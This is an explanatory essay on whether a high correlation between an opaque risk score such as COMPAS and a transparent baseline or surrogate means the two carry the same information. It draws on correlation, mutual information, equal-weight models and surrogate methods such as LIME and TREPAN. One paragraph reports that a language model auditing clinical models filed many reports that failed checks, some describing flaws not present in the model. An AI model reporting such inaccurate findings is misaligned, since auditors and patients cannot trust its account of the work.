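# Does a high correlation between an opaque model and a transparent baseline show that the two give the same information?

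## What a correlation between two models measures

An opaque model is one whose workings outsiders cannot read, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Many credit scores come from opaque models, as do some of the scores that American courts use to judge defendants. Researchers, auditors and vendors often compare an opaque model with a simple, readable one by running both on the same cases and computing the correlation between their scores. If the correlation is high, they may conclude that the two models give the same information. Whether they are right depends on what a correlation coefficient measures and what they mean by "the same information".

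Suppose a county pays for a secret model that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. An analyst writes a formula with two variables, age and number of prior convictions, applies it to a few thousand past defendants, and finds that its scores correlate at 0.95 with the secret model's. The analyst advises the county to stop paying, arguing that the secret model adds nothing.

The county is invented, but the same reasoning appears in published work. Davis (2008), in *Eigenfactor*, compared rankings of 165 medical journals by a plain count of citations and by the Eigenfactor, which gives more weight to citations from journals that are themselves much cited. The two correlated at 0.95, and Davis concluded that they "appear to provide very similar information". The Eigenfactor's method is public, though intricate, while the county's score is secret, but the inference from the correlation is the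 same.

### COMPAS

The best-known secret score of this type is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which criminal justice agencies across the United States use. Its owner, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Northpointe's field guide (2011) describes two main risk models, one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending, alongside scales that assess what help an offender needs. Each risk model produces a raw score, which can take any value. The software then converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

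The COMPAS questionnaire yields 137 variables, and critics often quote that number as the size of the model, as Rudin, Wang and Coker did in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). After the company, equivant, objected, they agreed in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* gives a still lower figure, stating that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". Much of the gap probably comes from how the inputs are counted. The company's guide for practitioners prints an equation for the violence score with five terms, but three of them are subscales that each combine several answers.

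That equation does not make the model readable, because every weight in it appears as the letter "w", without a value. Rudin and colleagues also found, in data from Broward County, Florida, that the score does not fall with age in a straight line, although the printed equation implies that it does. The company replied that the equation was an informal description. It also says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues answer that the defendant does not. So the model is opaque to the people it scores and to outside researchers, though perhaps not to its buyers. The company now also sells a revised version, COMPAS-R, and equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* advertises its scoring as "point-additive, transparent".

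### Baselines, surrogates and accuracy

The simple model in such a comparison may be a transparent baseline or a surrogate. A transparent baseline is a simple model whose full calculation anyone can read and whose builder never used the opaque model's outputs. The county analyst's formula is a baseline if the analyst fitted it to records of who reoffended. A surrogate is a stand-in for the opaque model, usually trained to copy it. The builder runs the opaque model on a set of cases, records its scores, and fits a readable model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, to those scores. The builder can do this without any data on the real outcomes.

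A correlation of 0.95 therefore has a different origin in each case. A surrogate is fitted to match the opaque model's score, so a high r shows that the fitting succeeded. A baseline is not fitted to match it, so the correlation arises because both models track the same outcome, use overlapping inputs, or produce scores that vary with a third factor such as age.

Agreement between two models is also separate from the accuracy of either. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish accuracy, which is how well a model predicts unseen cases, from fidelity, which is how well it imitates the opaque model. Discussions of COMPAS easily confuse the two. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found a linear formula with two features "nearly equivalent to COMPAS". That result concerns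 how often each is right, and it does not imply that their scores correlate at 0.95 or any other figure. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in their data. Two yes-or-no predictors that are each right for 65% of defendants can still disagree about 70% of them, if they never err on the same person. Two models can also agree about everybody and both be wrong.

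### r, R² and the residual

Write f for the opaque model's score and g for the simple model's. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

r = cov(f, g) / (s_f × s_g)

where s_f and s_g are the standard deviations of the two scores. The covariance on top comes from taking, for each case, the distance of f from its average and the distance of g from its average, multiplying the two, and averaging the products over all cases. The result runs from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when all the cases lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no straight-line tendency at all.

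R² is the share of the variance in one quantity that a model of it accounts for. Suppose the best-fitting straight line, a + b·g, is used to predict the opaque score f. The residual, f − (a + b·g), is the part of f that the simple model does not reproduce. For this line, R² is r squared, so r = 0.95 gives an R² of 0.90 and leaves about 10% of the variance in the residual. Because variance is in squared units, the standard deviation of the residual is √0.0975, or 31%, of the standard deviation of f. If the opaque score has a standard deviation of 15 points, the line typically misses it by nearly 5 points.

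Prediction fidelity is how closely a stand-in's outputs match those of the opaque model on a given set of cases. It can be measured in several ways, and the catalogue kept by the German research centre DFKI lists mean squared error, the share of matching classifications and Pearson correlation (r) among those in use. The choice matters because adding a constant to all of one model's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. If the opaque score f is always exactly 20 points above the simple score g, then r = 1, even though the two scores are never equal and a fixed cut-off could put many people on different sides. R² gives a different result if g itself is used as the prediction of f, without fitting a line first. If f has a standard deviation of 10, the average squared error is 400 against a variance of 100, so R² is −3.

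Correlation does not change when a constant is added to every score, which is harmless for some uses. COMPAS places people on its ten-point scale relative to a local population, so adding a constant to every raw score would not change anyone's place on it. But if a judge reads a score as a probability, the same shift would change the risk the judge sees.

The coefficient also depends heavily on which cases are included. *Big Macs and Eigenfactor Scores* (West, Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2009), a reply to Davis, illustrates this with a table of Big Mac prices and average hourly wages in 22 countries, both in local currency. The two columns correlate at 0.99, although an hour's wage buys 8.5 burgers in Denmark and about half a burger in China. Most of the variation in both columns comes from the size of the currency unit, since a burger costs 3,000 won in South Korea and 2.54 dollars in the United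 States. Without South Korea and Hungary, the correlation falls to about 0.47.

West and colleagues argued that journal size had inflated the correlation Davis found, just as currency did in the burger example. A journal's Eigenfactor is its influence per article times its number of articles, and its citation count is roughly its citations per article times the same number. Large journals therefore score high on both. They estimated that the two totals would correlate at about 0.6 across all journals even if the per-article measures were unrelated.

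Journal size explains less of Davis's result than it seems to. When West and colleagues removed the effect of size by comparing per-article measures, the correlation in the same medical field was still 0.954, though it was lower, at 0.818, over all 7,611 journals. Their argument about the ratio of Eigenfactor to citations holds up better. The ratio would be nearly constant if the two measures were interchangeable, but across all journals its standard deviation was 71% of its mean. Waltman and van Eck (2010) reached a similar view in *The relation between Eigenfactor, audience factor, and influence weight*. The journal indicators they compared all correlated above 0.75, but some of the relations became rather weak once they left out the highest-scoring journals.

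In the county's comparison, age could have the same effect as journal size. Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS seems to depend heavily on age, and the analyst's formula also includes age. Across defendants from 18 to 70, the two scores would correlate for that reason alone, even if they ranked the twenty-year-olds quite differently.

### Five meanings of "the same information"

Someone who calls two scores the same in information may have any of these in mind:

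1. The two models lead to the same decisions. A court that used the formula would detain and release the same people.
2. They hold the same predictive information about the outcome. Once the court knows the formula's score, the secret score does not improve the forecast of who will reoffend.
3. They use the same inputs. A change in a defendant's age or job history moves both scores, and by similar amounts.
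4. They behave alike on new cases, for example in another county, or after a change in policing alters who comes before the court.
5. They share an internal mechanism, which means that they reach the score by the same steps.

Two models can produce similar outputs from different inputs. For most people, a formula based on age would agree closely with one based on years since leaving school. Two copies of one program use the same mechanism, but they can lead to opposite decisions about the same person if a clerk mistypes a criminal record into one of them.

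The calculation of r uses only two scores for each case in a set. It does not use whether the person reoffended, so r alone cannot show that one score adds nothing to the other as a forecast, though it does limit how far the two scores can differ in accuracy. It also does not use the models' inputs, future cases or the steps by which each model calculates its score. Decisions are the closest of the five to what r measures because they follow from the scores, but they also depend on a cut-off, which r does not use.

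### Shannon's measure

Information has a technical meaning too, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. The mutual information of two scores is the average reduction in uncertainty about one of them that comes from learning the other. It is zero only if the scores are completely independent, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. In general r does not determine it. *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) gives the exact link for one special case, in which the two scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of them):

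I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

| r | R² | Spread of the residual, as a share of the spread of f | Shared information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 44% | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% | 1.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 14% | 2.83 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 4% | 4.48 |

Each bit halves the range within which the opaque score probably lies. The number of shared bits grows without limit as r approaches 1, and the seemingly small step from 0.95 to 0.99 adds more than one bit. Two continuous scores that determined each other exactly would share infinitely many bits, and no value of r below 1 marks where two scores become "nearly the same".

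A ten-point scale can carry at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information, which is what learning a defendant's COMPAS score gives if all ten scores are equally common. A baseline that is jointly normal with the raw score and correlates with it at 0.95 can supply at most 1.68 of those bits, about half. The county analyst may still be right, because Shannon's measure counts every distinction between scores equally, and the missing half may be noise with no bearing on who reoffends.

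The formula also depends on how the scores are distributed. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, showed that if each model's scores, taken separately, follow a bell curve, the formula gives a minimum for the shared information, and the true figure may be higher. Without that condition there is no useful minimum. In a version of their counterexample that uses risk scores, two models both give exactly 60 points to 990 of 1,000 defendants. Both give the other ten scores around 10, with a standard deviation of 5, and the two models' scores for those ten are unrelated. Then r is 0.99, but the shared information is only 0.08 bits, because almost all that either score conveys is whether a defendant is one of the ten. Foster and Grassberger think such an extreme case is unlikely in practice, except when there are outliers. To address the problem, they replace the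 scores with ranks before correlating them. A rank correlation of 0.95 guarantees at least 1.54 bits of shared information.

The inference fails in reverse as well: a modest r does not show that two scores differ in information. Let g follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let f = exp(g). Anyone who has one can calculate the other exactly, by taking the exponential or the logarithm. The covariance of the two is √e and the standard deviation of f is √(e(e − 1)), so

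r = 1 / √(e − 1) ≈ 0.76

Putting 0.76 into the formula for jointly normal scores would give 0.63 bits, but the shared information is actually infinite. The formula fails here because exp(g) is a curve and r measures only the straight-line part of a relation. Foster and Grassberger point out that reversibly stretching or bending a scale does not change mutual information. So for two scores whose logarithms are jointly normal, *Explicit mutual information for simple networks and neurons with lognormal activities* (2023) gives the same formula, with the correlation of the logarithms in place of r. If that correlation is 0.95, the scores share 1.68 bits whatever their spread, but the r between the scores is 0.92 when the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1 and 0.82 when they have a standard deviation of 2.

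Many risk models first compute a score on the log-odds scale and then convert it to a probability along an S-shaped curve. An auditor who compared the scores with the probabilities would find a correlation below 1, even though both came from the same model.

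## The case for treating the opaque model as redundant

The argument for cancelling the contract, as the county analyst wanted to do, does not require the formula and the secret model to work the same way, because the judge sees only a score. If the formula gives nearly everyone the same score as the secret model, or forecasts reoffending just as well, the county loses nothing by switching. It also saves the fee and gains a calculation that defendants can check. On this view, the vendor must show why the county still needs the secret model.

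Long questionnaires also create more opportunities for error. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score may use at most 26 of the answers. With 26 answers, about 23% of the scores would still be based on at least one mistyped answer, compared with 2% for a formula with two inputs.

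### Why the weights matter so little

A vendor's secret is often little more than a set of weights. COMPAS may be an example, since Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it. The output of a weighted sum usually depends more on which inputs are chosen than on their weights.

Take two inputs, X and Y, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let c be the correlation between them. One model computes X + 2Y and the other 2X + Y, so they disagree about which input deserves double weight. The correlation between their outputs is

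r = (4 + 5c) / (5 + 4c)

If the inputs are unrelated, the correlation r between the two sets of predictions is 0.80, an example that Dawes gives in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). If the correlation c between the inputs is 0.5, r rises to 0.93, because moving weight between inputs that rise and fall together changes the predictions less. The effect is stronger with many such inputs, and Wilks proved in 1938 that almost any set of weights then gives the same predictions.

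Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, concluded that people who care only about prediction will very rarely need unequal weights. The supporting theorem assumes k uncorrelated inputs, rescaled in the same way, with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. If the forecaster uses 0.5 for every input instead, each input reduces the share of the outcome's variance explained by the squared error in its weight. Wainer put the expected total loss at less than k/96, which is about 3% for three inputs.

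That figure is half what it should be. Wainer summed the squared errors over the range from 0.25 to 0.75 but did not divide by the range's width of 0.5. Laughlin published a correction in 1978. Pijl and Nijsse's *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*, a Dutch study of simplified regression weights from about the same time, gives the loss as k/48 for k inputs, or 6% for three. Pijl and Nijsse also tried equal weights on real data, using pupils' test scores and background to predict which type of secondary school they would reach. The losses were mostly small but exceeded 6% in two analyses.

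Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, also found that Wainer's assumptions cannot hold for more than three inputs. Uncorrelated inputs explain a share of the variance equal to the sum of their squared weights. If the weights vary around an average of 0.5, four inputs would explain more than 100% of the variance. Even three would explain about 81% on average, far more than forecasts of human behaviour usually achieve.

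Rozeboom replaced the theorem with an approximation for the squared correlation between a weighted sum and an equal-weight sum of the same inputs:

r² ≈ 1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

Here v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The coefficient α approaches 1 as the inputs become more numerous and more strongly correlated. For twenty inputs with an average correlation of 0.20 and v = 0.71, r² is 0.92 and r is 0.96. The approximation can be inaccurate if the inputs form two distinct groups. With the same weights and a second common factor half as strong as the first, r² could fall to about 0.80. Rozeboom still endorsed a restrained version of Wainer's claim, writing that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort" when there are many inputs that are at least modestly correlated.

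All these results require the forecaster to know whether each input raises or lowers the predicted outcome, and they weaken or fail if the inputs are negatively correlated. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked out the case of two inputs. If their correlation is zero or positive, the equally weighted total always correlates at 0.71 or more with the correctly weighted one. If their correlation is −0.93 and one input deserves three times the weight of the other, the equally weighted total captures only 12.4% of the variance in the correctly weighted one.

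Dawes and McClelland both discuss the choice of a new bullet for the Denver police in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury, so two researchers gave the criteria equal weight, and the city council accepted the resulting bullet. Dawes treats this as a success for simple addition. McClelland points out that the two desirable qualities, stopping power and a low risk of serious injury, correlated at −0.98. By McClelland's formula, if someone cared three times as much about one quality as the other, their scores for the bullets would have shared only about 4% of their variance with the equal-weight scores. Equal weights therefore settled the dispute without approximating what either side wanted.

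The county analyst's formula could have the same weakness. Youth and a long criminal record both raise the forecast, but young defendants have had less time to build up a record. If youth and record length are negatively correlated in the county's data, the weights matter more than Wainer's argument implies.

### Simple formulas against experts

The best-known evidence for simple sums comes from forecasts that experts used to make by judgement. Dawes studied 111 psychology students whom the University of Oregon admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 their teachers rated them on a five-point scale, from dropping out in academic difficulty to outstanding. Dawes took three measures from each student's application (the score on a standard admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college), rescaled them and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated at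 0.48 with the teachers' later ratings, while the admissions committee's ratings correlated with them at 0.19.

The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year. The 95% interval is therefore wide, from about −0.24 to 0.56, so this comparison alone does not show that the sum was better. Dawes's case is stronger because the same pattern appeared in four other tasks. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome.

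| Task | Human judges | Linear models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
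| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

To build the random-weight models, Dawes and Corrigan fixed only the sign of each weight and drew its size at random, ten thousand times per task. On average, these models equalled or beat the judges in every task. Dawes had already argued that such models were superior in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

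Equal weights also beat regression on new cases in three of the four tasks where Dawes could compare them. Regression estimates its weights from data, and with few cases it fits some of the noise. Dawes thinks regression needs 15 or 20 cases per input to beat equal weights. The grades study had 9 students per input, while the psychosis study, where regression won, had 78 patients per input.

The ellipse experiment comes closest to testing redundancy, because the experimenters knew the true rule. They gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products, so the effect of each feature depended on the other two. An equal-weight sum cannot represent that dependence, yet it correlated at 0.97 with the true values. Someone who needed only a good estimate of each value could have used the sum without knowing the rule.

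### Goldberg's models of clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested whether a surrogate could replace the expert it copied. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Goldberg compared the ratings with the hospitals' diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. He then fitted a separate weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

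The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31. The model was more accurate than its psychologist in 86% of the pairs. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

The models were typically more accurate than the psychologists, even though they did not copy them closely. The typical correlation between a psychologist and the corresponding model was 0.77, which leaves about 41% of the variance in the residual. Applying Goldberg's equations to the study's averages shows that removing this residual raised accuracy by 0.072, because most of it was inconsistency from causes such as tiredness and distraction. Removing it also lowered accuracy by 0.046, because it contained some valid judgement that a weighted sum could not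 express, so the net gain was 0.026. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, much of the inconsistency cancelled out and the model lost its advantage, with the averaged ratings scoring 0.35 and their model 0.33.

A high correlation is therefore not necessary for redundancy if the residual is mostly noise. But this result applies only partly to a secret computer program, which does not get tired and always returns the same score for the same answers. The program's residual may still be useless for predicting the outcome, but Goldberg's explanation gives no reason to presume so.

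### COMPAS and the three-rule list

For COMPAS, the case for redundancy rests on accuracy. Rudin presents a model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, a rule must remove at least one error per hundred cases to earn its place. Using data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these holds:

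- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20
- the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the defendant has more than three prior offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is a transparent baseline because CORELS fitted it to arrests, not to COMPAS scores. Rudin reports that its true and false positive and negative rates in Broward County are similar to those of COMPAS.

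Rudin concludes from this that courts should replace the opaque model, and suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Neither proposal assumes that the two models have the same content. Rudin thinks COMPAS does not depend heavily on criminal history, which appears in two of the readable model's three rules. Rudin also objects to using surrogate models as explanations.

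Rudin's claim that readable models usually match complex ones is mainly about structured data, such as tables listing people's age and number of arrests. When she studied failures of New York's electrical grid, she found that the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can make parts of such models readable without losing accuracy. Simple baselines such as a three-rule list or an equal-weight sum of pixels would not make an image classifier redundant.

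### Equal accuracy and agreement

Similar error rates do not show that COMPAS and the three rules flag the same people. Two models that are each right 65% of the time can disagree about as many as 70% of defendants, if they never make a mistake about the same person. They can also differ widely when some of their mistakes overlap. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants are later arrested, and that each model flags 325 of those 500 and 175 of the others. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree about 455 people, and the correlation between their yes-or-no predictions would be only 0.09.

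Nor does a high correlation guarantee equal accuracy. McCornack (1956), in *A Criticism of Studies Comparing Item-Weighting Methods*, objected to researchers who assumed that two ways of scoring a test must be equally valid because their results correlated highly. If one score correlates at a with the outcome and at r with a second score, the second score's correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere in the range

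a·r ± √((1 − a²)(1 − r²))

If the secret score correlates at 0.30 with reoffending and at 0.95 with the analyst's formula, the formula's own correlation with reoffending could be anything from −0.01 to 0.58. The extremes are unlikely, because the small difference between the scores would have to predict reoffending unusually well. But the analyst can rule them out only by checking the formula against actual outcomes.

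The level of agreement the county needs depends on how it uses the scores. Critics of Dawes objected that a correlation with the outcome ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A department with a fixed number of places, for example, needs a good ranking to choose the best applicants. If it cares only about the average quality of its intake, two equally accurate rankings will serve it equally well, even if they lead it to admit different students. The county could reason the same way if it used the scores only to estimate how many places a supervision programme will need. If it uses them to decide whom to detain, equal accuracy is not enough to make the secret model redundant. The analyst must also show that the county would treat few people differently under the formula, or that it has no reason to prefer the secret model's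 decisions about them.

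## The case for reading a transparent surrogate as an account of the opaque model

Suppose the county keeps the secret model, and a defence lawyer wants to know why it gave a client a score of 8. The analyst's formula cannot help, because the analyst fitted it to records of reoffending, not to the secret scores. A surrogate might help, because its builder fits it to those scores and, once the two agree closely, treats it as a description of the secret model. If the surrogate adds half a point for each prior conviction, the lawyer infers that the secret model does something similar. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) state in *Interpreting Random Forests* that this practice assumes people can interpret a surrogate in place of the black box if the two are similar enough.

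People who hold this view can still think the opaque model is needed. But they require more of the surrogate than someone who only wants to replace the opaque model, because their surrogate must respond to the same inputs in roughly the same way.

### Extracting a tree from a neural network

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a classification.

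TREPAN first replaces the training examples' true labels with the network's predictions. It then builds a decision tree one question at a time, adding each question where it can most improve the tree's match with the network. To find that place, it scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 30% of the cases and 20% disagreement scores 0.06, so TREPAN extends it before a branch with 10% of the cases and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.05.

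Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples in the lower branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases, drawing a random value for each input that is consistent with the answers already given on that branch. It runs the network on each new case, and has at least 1,000 cases for every question it chooses. In the experiments it stopped at 15 questions to keep the tree readable.

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test cases that the tree and the network classified the same way. The last column below follows from their other figures because each case has only two possible labels.

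| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of extracted tree | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data (C4.5) | Fidelity of extracted tree | Share of the network's errors that the extracted tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 58% |
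| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 83% |

Two accurate models will agree on most cases because both are usually right, so shared errors are better evidence than overall agreement that the tree describes the network. The heart disease tree passes this check easily. The promoter tree agrees with its network 85.7% of the time but reproduces fewer than half of the network's mistakes, so an auditor using the tree to find those mistakes would miss most of them.

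### Explaining one prediction at a time

TREPAN's tree is a global surrogate, meant to describe the network on every case. A local surrogate describes the opaque model only near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method for building one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain why a classifier labelled an online post as atheist rather than Christian, LIME works as follows:

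1. It makes thousands of variants of the post by deleting random selections of words.
2. It runs the classifier on each variant.
3. It gives each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post. A variant at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.
4. It fits a weighted sum g that uses only a few words, choosing them and their weights to make the total of weight × (f − g)² over all the variants small, where f is the classifier's output.

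The explanation consists of the words in g and their weights. In this example, the classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. A reader could see this fault immediately from the surrogate, but not from the accuracy figure.

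Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image regions can explain why. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well, though LIME can report how poor the fit is.

LIME samples at random, so two runs can also give different explanations of the same prediction, as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) discusses. Researchers have since changed the surrogates and the tests. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fits curved surrogates and measures their error on 50,000 invented cases around the original. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores surrogates on R², on stability, and on whether similar cases receive similar explanations. A surrogate could do well on all these measures and still identify the wrong inputs, because none of them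 compares the explanation with the inputs the model is known to use.

### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate can match its target perfectly if its size is not limited. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) can be turned into a single tree that gives identical outputs, though even the smallest such tree may be far too big to read.

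Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, give a recent measure of how much complexity extra fidelity can add. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 clinical inputs, and had the language model GPT-6 Astra build surrogates for 32 of them using only the predictions they returned. These surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's. They left about two-fifths less of the variance unexplained, but typically had 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. Few people could say what a sum of 128 terms implies for a given patient, even though anyone can check the sum.

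The audit still found real faults. Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed, and GPT-6 Astra reported it in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to find the flaws, by people who knew what kinds to expect, found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures were real but small steps in the model's output, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. For describing what a model does, being able to query it mattered much more than being able to see its weights. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates for two neural networks had an R² of 0.951 when it could see the weights and 0.947 when it could not.

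The other way to make a surrogate more faithful without adding terms is to have it cover fewer cases. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, trained a neural network on a toy problem with two inputs and fitted simple surrogates inside circles of different sizes around one case. As the circle shrank, the surrogate agreed more with the network, and its weight on the first input changed from positive to negative.

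The same could happen with a risk score that rises from age 18 to 25 and falls slowly afterwards. A straight line fitted to all defendants would give age a negative weight, but one fitted only to defendants close to age 20 would give it a positive one. Each line summarises its own range fairly, so a lawyer who quoted either weight without stating the range would mislead the court. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore advises people who publish surrogates to define the neighbourhood, report what share of test cases the local surrogates fit acceptably, and flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

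### Distill-and-Compare

TREPAN and LIME both need to run the opaque model on invented cases, which the owner of a secret score may not allow. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) instead used past cases with some inputs, the secret score and the real outcome, which outsiders more often have. It is the best evidence that a surrogate can reveal what an opaque model uses, because independent information about the right answer was available in two of its four audits.

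They trained two models on the same cases and inputs. The mimic model is a surrogate, fitted to the secret scores. The outcome model is a transparent baseline, fitted to what happened. Both have the same additive form:

prediction = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs of inputs

Each h is a curve showing how much one input adds to the prediction at each value of that input. Because the contributions add up, an auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's and see at which ages the secret score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues put a confidence interval around each difference to avoid mistaking noise for a finding. They also had to put scores and outcomes on a common scale. In the Chicago police data, for instance, the actual risk was nearly flat for scores below 350 and climbed steeply for higher ones, so they transformed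 the score to make this relationship linear before fitting the mimic.

The first test used a published formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. The formula gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues scored 126,457 stops with this formula and gave the mimic all 40 inputs in the data. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other inputs a weight of 0.

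The second, harder test used data that Chicago's police had released behind a score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The data contained 16 inputs, and the police said the score used 8 of them. The mimic gave importance to those 8 and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model also gave importance to the unused inputs. Those inputs therefore carried some information about shootings, and the mimic left them out because the score did not use them. This check assumes that the police described their own model correctly.

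Tan and colleagues had no such answer to check against for the loan company Lending Club. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years, but this change was much smaller in the mimic of the company's score than in the model of actual outcomes. They suggest that the company may have updated its score slowly, but they say that the two models can differ for several reasons and that only further tests could show which is right.

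### The test for missing inputs

COMPAS was the hardest of the four to copy. The mimic's typical error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale. If all ten scores were equally common, that would mean an R² of about 0.5 and a correlation of about 0.7. A random forest did no better, which suggests that the additive form was not the problem. A shortage of cases was not the problem either, since adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

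Tan and colleagues suspected that the data, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, lacked some of the score's inputs, and they devised a test for this. Suppose the data do not include job history, but COMPAS uses it and it helps to predict reoffending. Both the mimic and the outcome model will then be badly wrong about people with unusual job histories, so their errors should tend to be large for the same people.

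For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the correlation was at most 0.03. The COMPAS correlation is small, and errors can also coincide because both models handle the same rare cases badly. But the correlation and the failure of every type of mimic together make missing inputs the most likely explanation. The test cannot detect a missing input that the score uses but that is unrelated to the outcome.

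### What the successes depended on

The New York test succeeded under ideal conditions. The data included every input of the formula, the formula was a weighted sum, and the scores contained no noise. Given enough varied cases, only one set of weights could then reproduce the scores exactly. These conditions rarely all hold for secret scores, and when one is absent, the surrogate can be wrong without any obvious sign.

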